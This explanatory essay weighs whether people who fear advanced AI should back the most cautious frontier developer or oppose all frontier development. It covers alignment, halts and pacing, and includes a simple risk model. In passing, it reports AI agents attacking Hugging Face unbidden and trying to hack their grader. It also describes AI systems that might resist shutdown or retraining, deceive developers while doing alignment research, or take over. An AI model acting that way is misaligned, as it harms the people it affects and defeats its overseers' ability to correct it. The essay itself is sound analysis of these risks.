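# Backing the most cautious frontier AI developer or opposing all frontier development

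## The dispute and the people in it

People who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be extremely dangerous disagree about which developers, if any, to support. Some support the developer they judge most careful, usually Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Some would rather trust a government project. Others oppose everyone building such systems, including the most careful developer, and want the work to stop.

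A programmer with a job offer from an AI company faces this choice. So does a saver deciding whether to buy the company's shares, a voter deciding whether to back a candidate who wants a ban, and a writer deciding whether to praise the company's safety research or attack its business. They may hold the same view of the danger and still choose differently. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described the dilemma many safety researchers inside the companies feel: either they stop and less conscientious people take their place, or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm.

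### The danger and the proposed remedies

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few organisations do this because it takes vast computing power, a lot of money and scarce expertise. A firm that builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and keep doing so as it grows more capable. The second part is harder. Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing its goals down line by line, and then test how it behaves. Good behaviour in the tests is evidence about later behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher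 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Imperfect alignment could lead to loss of control, and not just to faulty products, if a system acquires a goal in training that nobody intended. The system would then have a reason to keep people from switching it off or retraining it, since either would get in the way of the goal. A weak system could do little to stop them, but one that outperforms its overseers at planning, persuasion and computer intrusion might succeed, and then nobody could correct the original mistake.

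A milder version of this has already happened. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, that the attacks had nothing to do with their task, and that the agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought a takeover of much of the internet might be possible within six to twelve months. That forecast assumes that the faults persist as agents become more capable. According to Nolan, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although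 the consequences can be worse when they don't.

Insiders as well as outsiders have estimated the overall risk, though their estimates are judgements rather than measurements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. In a 2022 survey, which Nolan also cites, machine learning researchers typically gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when they were asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

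Much of the recent alarm concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point but is moving towards it. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose most of the research goals. Anthropic later gave a figure above 90 percent in the filing for its share offering, and critics at a think tank quoted that figure against the company in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Lines of code overstate real progress, as Anthropic concedes.

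Recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes the alignment problem worse by shortening the time available for safety work between model generations. It may also pass faults from one model to the next. The Information, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic's own warning that unintended goals "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

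A halt here means an enforced international stop to developing more capable frontier AI. The governments of countries with frontier developers, above all the United States and China, would have to agree to it. They would have to define which training runs and research the ban covers, inspect data centres for compliance, and penalise anyone who cheated. Inspection is the weak point. Benton warns that a company could go through runaway self-improvement, or lose control of its systems, without the public ever knowing. Even a voluntary agreement among companies to restrain themselves would currently expose them to antitrust liability.

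A smaller request is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei favours pacing and says it "does not mean halting model training". In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Who finds the choice hardest

An alignment pessimist thinks that aligning superhuman AI is very hard, or that nobody will manage it in time. Not everyone in the dispute is a pessimist. Someone who regards alignment as a difficult but tractable engineering problem can comfortably back a careful developer, because care helps solve such a problem. Someone who expects governments to secure a halt within a few years can just as comfortably oppose every developer, since little is lost by refusing to back the least bad one if none of them gets to finish.

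A pessimist who also doubts that a halt will come thinks that even the careful developer will probably fail, though perhaps it is somewhat less likely to fail than a careless one. Supporting the careful developer means helping to run a risk that the pessimist considers intolerable, for what may be a small reduction in that risk. But opposing it may not stop anybody, and may leave frontier development to people who worry less. The choice therefore depends largely on how much safer the careful developer is and how much opposition raises the chance of a halt, and nobody has measured either.

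Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, shows how far the two sides can share premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future. The post also argues that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Many people who oppose all frontier development would agree with all of these claims, but Carlsmith still took the job, to help design Claude's character.

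### The parties

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they distrusted OpenAI's approach to safety. Its leaders are the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Its rivals include Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic calls its strategy a "race to the top", meaning competition that pushes rival developers towards safer practice.

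Several organisations recur on the critical side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on alignment for many years, concluded that the problem was nowhere near solved, and now argues for an international halt. Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI to campaign for a pause by treaty. ControlAI, led by its founder Andrea Miotti, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence.

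The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, combines research with advocacy. It fits less neatly with the other three because in 2023 it gathered the signatures of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leaders of all four organisations signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 denunciation of Anthropic, though it does not call for a halt or commit its signatories to one.

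Safety researchers inside the companies do not, as a group, belong to either camp. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Nolan, he complained that colleagues there understand the danger well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would act as responsibly. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote about the danger and kept their jobs.

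A state-run project would put frontier development under direct government control, as the Manhattan Project did with the atomic bomb. It could remove the commercial motive to rush, but the rivalry between states would remain.

### Kinds of support and opposition

"Supporting Anthropic" can mean very different things, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

Jobs at an AI developer differ in their effects. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, distinguishes roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research or protecting models from theft, from the large majority, which mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) suggests avoiding the second kind as a rule of thumb, with exceptions. The distinction is blurry. For example, training models on human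 ratings of their answers began as an alignment technique, but it also made the models far more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would fill the post anyway, because a company that makes an offer has reason to think the candidate is better than the next in line, and doing harmful work better makes things worse.

Investing gives a developer capital when the investor buys newly issued shares. Buying existing shares from another holder sends the company nothing, but the demand supports the share price, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Employees paid this way are therefore also investors. Carlsmith accepted equity while acknowledging the conflict of interest, since people who decide to slow down for safety could lose a lot of money by doing so. One consideration in favor of accepting equity was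 how much employees might donate. In the discussion beneath Carlsmith's post, a colleague wrote that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity.

Customers provide revenue. A business that needs a frontier model and picks Anthropic's over OpenAI's shifts money from one developer to another, while a business that would otherwise have bought nothing increases the total going to frontier developers.

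Anthropic's strategy depends on praise, which may be the easiest form of support to give. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. Anthropic's reputation attracts talent, which gives it leverage over rivals. Critics attack its reputation for safety because they agree that it is valuable.

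Lobbying alongside a developer is different again. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full RSI, and pacing. A campaigner could back such a law because it would bind Anthropic too, without thinking better of the company for proposing it.

Opposition also comes in degrees. The mildest is to refuse the job, the shares or the subscription. People who refuse privately avoid taking part but don't make their objection known. Public criticism goes further, but criticizing a single company can unintentionally send its recruits and customers to a less careful one. Campaigning for a ban avoids that problem because a ban applies to all developers, but it works only if governments act. Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence, some only RSI, and some any model more capable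 than today's. Coxon has moved through all three degrees, first resigning, then denouncing the race, and then speaking at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

Many people hold positions between these two. Someone can welcome a single act, such as Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators employee-like access, without endorsing the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argued that the head of the company winning the race should not set its speed. Carlsmith works for Anthropic but supports "the right kind of global prohibition" on superintelligence, and thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, and thinks that even holding progress at its present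 pace could be a win.

By early December 2026 Anthropic was a listed company and one of the leaders in AI capability. Its November flotation on Nasdaq raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It had more than 5,000 employees, and its market value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading towards $1 trillion. It had also lost support. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows think it the company most likely to get everyone killed.

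## The lesser-evil argument for backing the most cautious developer

The lesser-evil argument holds that someone will build dangerous AI in any case, so people who fear it should back the developer least likely to cause a disaster. Carlsmith holds that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of any company building superintelligence, and that the only viable reason for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway.

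The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument publicly in the autumn of 2026, when he attacked a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people at frontier developers to stop work at once, whatever rivals do, and to tell governments and the press why. Alexander wanted to keep a "plan C" available. Under this plan, as Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the good companies would build as long a lead as they could, spend it on making their most powerful system safer, and release that system just before less careful rivals caught up. According to a hostile reply by Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so plan C is a fallback in case the world fails to agree on one.

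Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
2. Developers differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster.
3. Backing the careful developer makes it more likely to lead, or gives it more influence over its rivals.
4. Backing does not speed up the race, or reduce the chance of a halt, by enough to cancel that gain.
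5. The supporter has no better use for the same money, work or political effort.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

Katja Grace questioned this assumption in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace observed that people who work on alignment are eager to put enormous effort into very hard technical problems, yet treat the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. It is far from obvious that slowing the development of AI that could take over the world is much harder than designing a safe version before anyone else designs a dangerous one.

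Believing that others will race can also help make it true. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives the example of two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the competitor does, and eventually 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too, because winning would lower the risk by 10 points and let it shape the world if humanity survives. But a country that expects its competitor to hold back would add 40 points of extinction risk by rushing, so it should usually hold back as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both cooperation and racing are stable once each side expects the other to do the same.

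Carlsmith also sees that this hope could fail, because a government or company that does not believe in the danger will rush regardless, leaving everyone else to choose between 50 and 60 again. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). But China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Agreement among American executives is therefore easier to imagine than it was, but an international halt still looks unlikely. That is enough for the lesser-evil argument to begin, since it only requires a halt to be improbable.

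### Whether the careful developer is safer, and whether backing helps

Even some of Anthropic's critics think its models behave better than its main rival's. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists in its favour that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning that they misbehave less in the ordinary ways that present-day models do.

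A pessimist will doubt that this tells us much about superintelligence. Carlsmith describes the most promising plan as either getting lucky or getting weaker AIs to solve the alignment problem quickly, while researchers struggle to check the work and the AIs may be undermining it. If that plan is nearly hopeless, a developer's caution will not improve the odds much.

Defenders reply that nobody knows that it is hopeless. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread started by a critic of Anthropic, one participant put spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion. A company that adds similar sums to both would increase safety work by a far larger proportion. The participant argued that it would be odd if humanity could survive $200 billion of capabilities work with $0.1 billion of safety work, but not $210 billion with $1 billion. Extra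 safety work might well matter more than extra capabilities work at those levels. But the example assumes that the company spends about a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities, and the participant gave no evidence that any frontier developer does.

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that precautions, such as more monitoring during training or a delay when something looks risky, are expensive, and that only a company with a lead and some market power can take them. Decker also argues that if the leaders paused, less careful companies would catch up. Decker is not an alignment pessimist, and in the same post, which the company Mechanize sponsored, puts any realistic path to AI killing everyone at least three years away.

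CA23 expects any lead Anthropic has to be less than a month, which is very little time for the scientific advances Carlsmith thinks necessary. Carlsmith points out that when everyone is racing, nobody may gain much of a lead, even if they all intend to use it for safety. Buterin goes further and argues that plan C is, in practice, the same as plain racing, because both call for the good side to accelerate.

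If leads are this short, the case for backing the most cautious developer depends more on its influence. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The calls for a slowdown in September seem to be a good example, since two rival chief executives endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive. But TechRadar noted that the calls came suddenly after a leading researcher resigned from Anthropic, so some of the credit may belong to the researcher, who had withdrawn support.

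### What backing costs

Backing a careful developer can strengthen a competitor in the race and enlarge a business that would lose heavily from a halt. Carlsmith acknowledges that frontier companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. A developer that wins support by promising to beat China may also make a treaty with China harder to reach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the line "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" from Amodei's latest essay on pacing. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, both want to stop antagonising China if a treaty will be necessary.

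Supporters also give up whatever effect a dramatic refusal might have. One participant in Samin's thread argued that if Anthropic shut down a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the public and employees at rival companies would take the danger much more seriously. Others in the thread thought the rivals would carry on. No frontier developer has tried this, so neither prediction has been tested.

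Backing the most cautious developer might even make a halt more likely. A frontier developer can show regulators how to test for danger, publish evidence that sceptics find credible and lobby for rules that bind its competitors. Carlsmith thinks these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and feels worse about an imagined world without the company, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the frontier, than about the present one. Carlsmith admits to being less sure than one would like.

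A supporter might also have other options. A researcher might achieve more at a non-profit or in government, and Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the available safety talent. Supporters could also press the company to do something between racing and quitting. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a developer stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

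These proposals are attractive because a careful developer whose pause fails loses some time but not necessarily its place at the frontier. However, companies are hard to persuade to adopt them. Amodei rejects pausing altogether, and Irving himself warns that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which they seldom like to do. Someone without much influence over Anthropic may still have to choose between supporting it as it is and opposing it.

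### The comparison in figures

One commenter in Samin's thread imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15 percent if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30 percent if another company does. That gap is a reason to back Anthropic, but the commenter agreed that doing so would lower the risk by less than 15 points. Backing Anthropic would only sometimes change which company is first, and it may make a halt less likely.

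A simple model puts these effects together. Let *h* be the chance of a halt if people oppose every frontier developer, and *d* the amount by which backing the careful one lowers that chance. Let *q* be the chance of being first that backing shifts from a rival to the careful developer. The risk of disaster is *r_o* if a rival is first and *r_c* if the careful developer is. For simplicity, suppose that a halt removes the risk entirely and that without backing a rival is certain to be first. Then:

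Risk when opposing = (1 − *h*) × *r_o*

Risk when backing = (1 − *h* + *d*) × (*r_o* − *q*(*r_o* − *r_c*))

In the second line, the first bracket is the chance that no halt happens. The second bracket is the average risk once the careful developer has won some of the races a rival would have won.

The inputs here are invented for illustration: *h* = 0.10, *d* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.3. Opposition gives a 10 percent chance of a halt. Backing cuts that to 7 percent but shifts 30 percentage points of the chance of being first from less cautious developers to the most cautious one. If alignment is moderately difficult, the risk is 30 percent if a less cautious developer is first and 15 percent if the most cautious one is. Opposing then leaves a risk of 0.90 × 0.30, or 27.0 percent, and backing leaves 0.93 × 0.255, or 23.7 percent, so backing is the better choice. If alignment is very hard, with risks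 of 95 and 90 percent, opposing is better.

| Invented case | *h* | *d* | *r_o* | *r_c* | Risk when opposing | Risk when backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate difficulty | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 27.0% | 23.7% |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Very hard, no halt possible | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Moderate difficulty, halt as likely as not | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 15.0% | 16.6% |

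The result reverses because backing gains less and loses more in the very hard case. The gain is (1 − *h*) × *q* × (*r_o* − *r_c*), the value of having a safer developer in front. It falls from about 4 points of risk in the moderate case to 1.4 in the very hard case, where the careful developer is only 5 points safer. The loss is *d* multiplied by the average risk that remains without a halt. It rises from 0.8 points to 2.8, because nearly every path without a halt ends in disaster in the very hard case. If there is no chance of a halt to lose, the loss is zero and even a small safety advantage makes backing the better choice.

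The case for backing the most cautious developer depends on how much safer it is in proportion to its rivals, not just on how high the risk is. If it could halve a 95 percent risk, backing it would still be clearly better than opposing all development. Pessimists who think alignment is very hard usually also think that ordinary care makes little difference, and the second belief is the one that favours opposition.

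One person's job or savings will not change the odds by 30 points, but the same trade-off applies on a smaller scale. With the moderate figures, each percentage point lost from the probability of a halt must add a little over 2 points to the careful developer's chance of being first. With the very hard figures, it must add about 21. An engineer who helps Anthropic win without affecting politics may therefore be justified even if a lobbyist who helps it defeat a treaty is not.

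Few people are certain how hard alignment is, and someone unsure which of the two cases holds would need to give the very hard one a probability of about 69 percent before opposition gave the lower overall risk. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimates a 50 percent chance of disaster if development proceeds as fast as possible. With *r_o* set to 50 percent and the invented values of *h*, *d* and *q* unchanged, backing the careful developer gives the lower overall risk only if that developer's risk is below about 45 percent. A gap of that size is plausible, but nobody has shown that it exists. Christiano himself recommends pausing work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

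The table's last row shows that a realistic prospect of a halt can favour opposition even when alignment is only moderately hard. This assumes that backing removes the same share of the chance of a halt as before, 30 percent. Opposition then becomes the better choice once the chance of a halt exceeds about 37 percent in the moderate case and about 5 percent in the very hard case. If backing instead reduced the chance by only 3 percentage points, however likely a halt was, backing would still be the better choice in the moderate case with a 50 percent chance of a halt.

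### What the comparison leaves out

The most obvious omission is that backing the careful developer may speed up the whole race, which would leave everyone less time for safety work and raise both *r_o* and *r_c*. In the moderate case, backing loses its advantage if both rise by about 14 percent of their original values, to roughly 34 and 17 percent. In the very hard case with no halt possible, a rise of less than 2 percent is enough. A small effect on speed could therefore remove a pessimist's reason for backing a developer.

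Influence on rivals, by contrast, strengthens the case for backing the most cautious developer. In the very hard case, backing it is as good as opposing all development if doing so persuades rivals to take precautions that lower their own risk from 95 percent to just under 93 percent. A reduction this small is enough because it applies in every race the cautious developer loses. Someone who believes in such influence can therefore support Anthropic without expecting it to win.

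The careful developer may also become less careful once it leads. Carlsmith would like to be more confident that Anthropic would drop out when it should, despite commercial and institutional momentum. With the moderate figures, *r_c* can rise from 15 to nearly 27 percent before opposing all frontier development becomes the better choice. The developer could therefore become a fair amount less careful and still be worth backing, but this margin shrinks quickly if backing it also speeds up the race.

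The model also assumes that the outcome depends only on which company builds human-level AI first. A participant in Samin's thread objected that the other companies would go on to build it even if Anthropic had already done so. If the first system gave no protection against the next, the world would face both the 15 percent risk and the 30 percent risk. If these were independent, they would combine to 40.5 percent regardless of which company was first. A defender answered that the first company's position could matter even without a monopoly, because it may strongly affect what the technology is first used for and how it is regulated.

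A halt could also fail or leave some danger behind. Assuming a 10 percent risk after a halt, as in Carlsmith's example of mutual restraint, cuts the advantage of opposing in the very hard case from 1.5 points to 1.2. The model leaves out the good that advanced AI might do, so delay appears to have no downside. Amodei cites those benefits as a reason not to pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of stopping too much are tiny compared with those of stopping too little, since people would be unlikely to forget a valuable technology and could start again.

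### The dispute over using figures at all

One defender in Samin's thread challenged the critics to produce a numerical model showing that supporting Anthropic was a bad bet, or admit they were confused. The critics answered that some considerations are hard to quantify. One asked how people would react if they learned that a company was creating minds with a double-digit percentage chance of killing everyone, and suspected that the company's small share of the total risk would not reassure them. Mowshowitz argues that the burden of proof is on the builders, and that they need a very good reason to continue.

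Another participant said that only consequences should count in decisions about extinction, so anything that makes extinction less likely is worth doing. An opponent agreed that consequences are what matter in the end, but thought people do better by refusing outright to build an "extinction machine", because they are so bad at predicting the consequences of their actions.

That criticism applies especially to *r_c*. The people who know most about how safe a developer is often work there or own its shares, and Carlsmith lists expecting one's own AI to be safer than a competitor's among the usual motives for racing. Staff at several companies can each sincerely expect this. They cannot all be right that their own company is the safest, but the lesser-evil argument would imply that they should all keep building.

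## The argument for opposing every frontier developer

The oppose-all position is that no frontier developer, however careful by comparison, should receive support. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). MIRI (2026) was slightly more cautious in May, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome.

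Four arguments support this position, and campaigners often use several at once. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others. If frontier development is not going to be halted, some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### What the campaigners want instead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models of a kind that already existed when the team wrote the draft. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000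 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research aimed at superintelligence. The halt might last decades, though people could go on using existing models.

PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, and its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* rejects the idea that Anthropic is a special case among AI companies.

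None of these proposals depends on the careful developer stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, thinks that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would fire and replace him. He also thinks that closing 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of the victims.

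### No developer could control superintelligence

Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than other developers' and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that "all of them should be treated the same way by the law".

He thinks the differences hardly matter because no developer has the knowledge that the task requires. Nobody can interpret the hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts, and good behaviour in tests is especially weak evidence about a system that has become able to invent technologies and give itself new options. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a superintelligence that escaped control might not leave anyone able to try again.

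Anthropic hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, but Carlsmith expects researchers to struggle to check that work. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years would also be able to deceive its developers. Even spotting flaws might not help, because the developers could keep asking for new proposals until they got one too complicated for them to find its flaws.

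Ending the commercial race would not make frontier development safe either. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a joint international laboratory to a group of alchemists, who still could not turn lead into gold by working together. They also doubt that its managers would spend decades refusing to proceed. The Chernobyl operators had already attempted their safety test three times before the disaster, and NASA had delayed the Challenger launch three times before going ahead.

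This argument holds only if alignment is nearly certain to fail, while a much lower risk would justify the treaty. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough for a halt, but at that level of risk, it could still matter a great deal which developer came first. Lawfare's review called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is. Nolan reported Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. This supports the claim that the necessary knowledge is missing, but it does not show that all developers are about equally lethal.

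If a halt is out of reach, the argument no longer favours opposition. Any safety advantage is then a reason to back the careful developer, unless backing it speeds up the race. But that advantage is tiny if every developer is almost certain to fail, so an extreme pessimist should be close to indifferent between backing that developer and opposing them all, unless there is a halt worth working for.

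The difficulty of alignment does not settle the policy by itself. *Seth Herd's Shortform* summarizes the usual view that humanity must shut development down or probably die if alignment is very hard, and that people should mainly work on alignment if it is easier. A commenter replied that someone could expect disaster and still think government involvement would make things worse. Someone else could think the danger is moderate and still want governments to end the race.

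### A respected developer makes a ban less likely

Even if Anthropic is somewhat safer, its reputation may protect the whole industry. Legislators who meet a company that talks seriously about extinction may conclude that responsible people are managing the risk. Researchers who would never have joined an openly reckless company may join Anthropic. The essay *What just happened?* makes a related charge, that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety".

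Yudkowsky and Soares think observers judge Anthropic too leniently because they compare it with its rivals. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they point to Amodei's testimony to Congress, which compared near-future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, useful machines that can kill if badly designed. They find the comparison disingenuous because he puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They argue that a company that really felt forced to race would be begging world leaders to end the race. ControlAI compares such talk to that of a skilled tobacco lobbyist, who shows deep concern about the harm and promises to carry on "responsibly".

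A person can accept this argument without thinking alignment nearly hopeless, as long as they believe that a halt would be better than careful building and that the careful developer's reputation makes a halt less likely. The second claim, which is political, is the weaker one. When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, news outlets around the world reported it as a call for a pause. ControlAI objected that it was not one, and noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told CNN soon afterwards, "We're going to keep building it." But Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the same post as a sign that companies recognised the need to slow down, and said this "should give everyone hope". ControlAI may be right about what Anthropic intended and still underrate the post's effect, because a warning from a leading developer put the idea of a pause in headlines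 that campaigners would have struggled to get themselves.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. If a halt is impossible, Anthropic's reputation can't prevent one, and the argument is much weaker. It then rests on a narrower worry that trust in one company will weaken ordinary regulation or draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier work.

### Nobody agreed to the risk

According to the legitimacy argument, no private body may impose a risk of death on everyone without their consent. Yudkowsky sorts dangerous products by whom they endanger. If a product threatens only customers who understand what they are buying, the decision is between them and the company. If it threatens bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live. A product that can kill someone on the other side of the planet calls for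 a treaty, because nobody can escape the danger by moving.

Some people make the same complaint about AI without predicting extinction. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes AI's harms, existential or not, to companies' power to make unilateral decisions without oversight that affect many people.

The legitimacy argument assumes very little about alignment. It would hold even if the chance of killing everyone were 1 percent, and Amodei's own estimate is at least ten times that. The argument is also distinct from the claim that no one can control superintelligence. If an informed public agreed to run a 10 percent risk, the legitimacy objection would largely disappear, but Yudkowsky and Soares would object as strongly as before. The 2025 public statement against superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, combines both ideas by calling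 for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in".

The legitimacy argument holds even if a halt is out of reach, because a rival's willingness to endanger everyone doesn't give Anthropic permission to do so. But Anthropic's involvement might reduce the risk people face. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, and people threatened by a reckless developer might similarly prefer a careful one to take part. Defenders of the argument can reply that a surgeon is licensed, is accountable for mistakes and did not help to spread the disease. They can add that a company needn't guess what the public would accept, because it could ask governments to decide. Amodei's proposals for legislation are a step in that direction, although he would keep building in the meantime.

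MIRI's treaty would not obtain everyone's consent either. It would give control to an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China, and it would deny people some of the benefits of better AI. Forbidding an activity is easier to justify than risking people's lives, but people who lost a possible cure because of the treaty would not have voted on it.

### Refusing to help, whatever others do

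A person can also refuse, as a fixed rule, to help build frontier AI systems. If two people plan to murder a man, a third may not murder him first on the grounds that the others would have done it more efficiently. Many people think a similar rule forbids helping to build something that may kill everyone. They also distrust exceptions to the rule, because an engineer offered a very large salary has a strong incentive to find the case for joining persuasive. A firm rule protects against that bias better than judging each offer on its merits does.

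Yudkowsky makes this argument but, unusually, concedes its main weakness. AI researchers tell themselves that others would take their place if they left, and he says this is true "whether or not you consider it an excuse". If so, refusing to work on AI needs a justification other than slowing it down.

Like the legitimacy argument, the policy requires only a serious danger, not a halt or extreme pessimism. It would no longer apply if alignment were solved. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* sets the threshold at a very low but "not zero" risk.

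Opponents reply that most moral rules allow exceptions in emergencies, and that refusing to join when joining would clearly make extinction less likely puts a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. Nobody knows whether joining has this effect, which weakens the reply. The policy is also narrower than opposing every developer. It rules out building frontier models and probably funding them, but a person could turn down a job at Anthropic on principle and still praise its safety research, vote for a law it supports and hope it stays ahead of Meta.

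### What opposition does in practice

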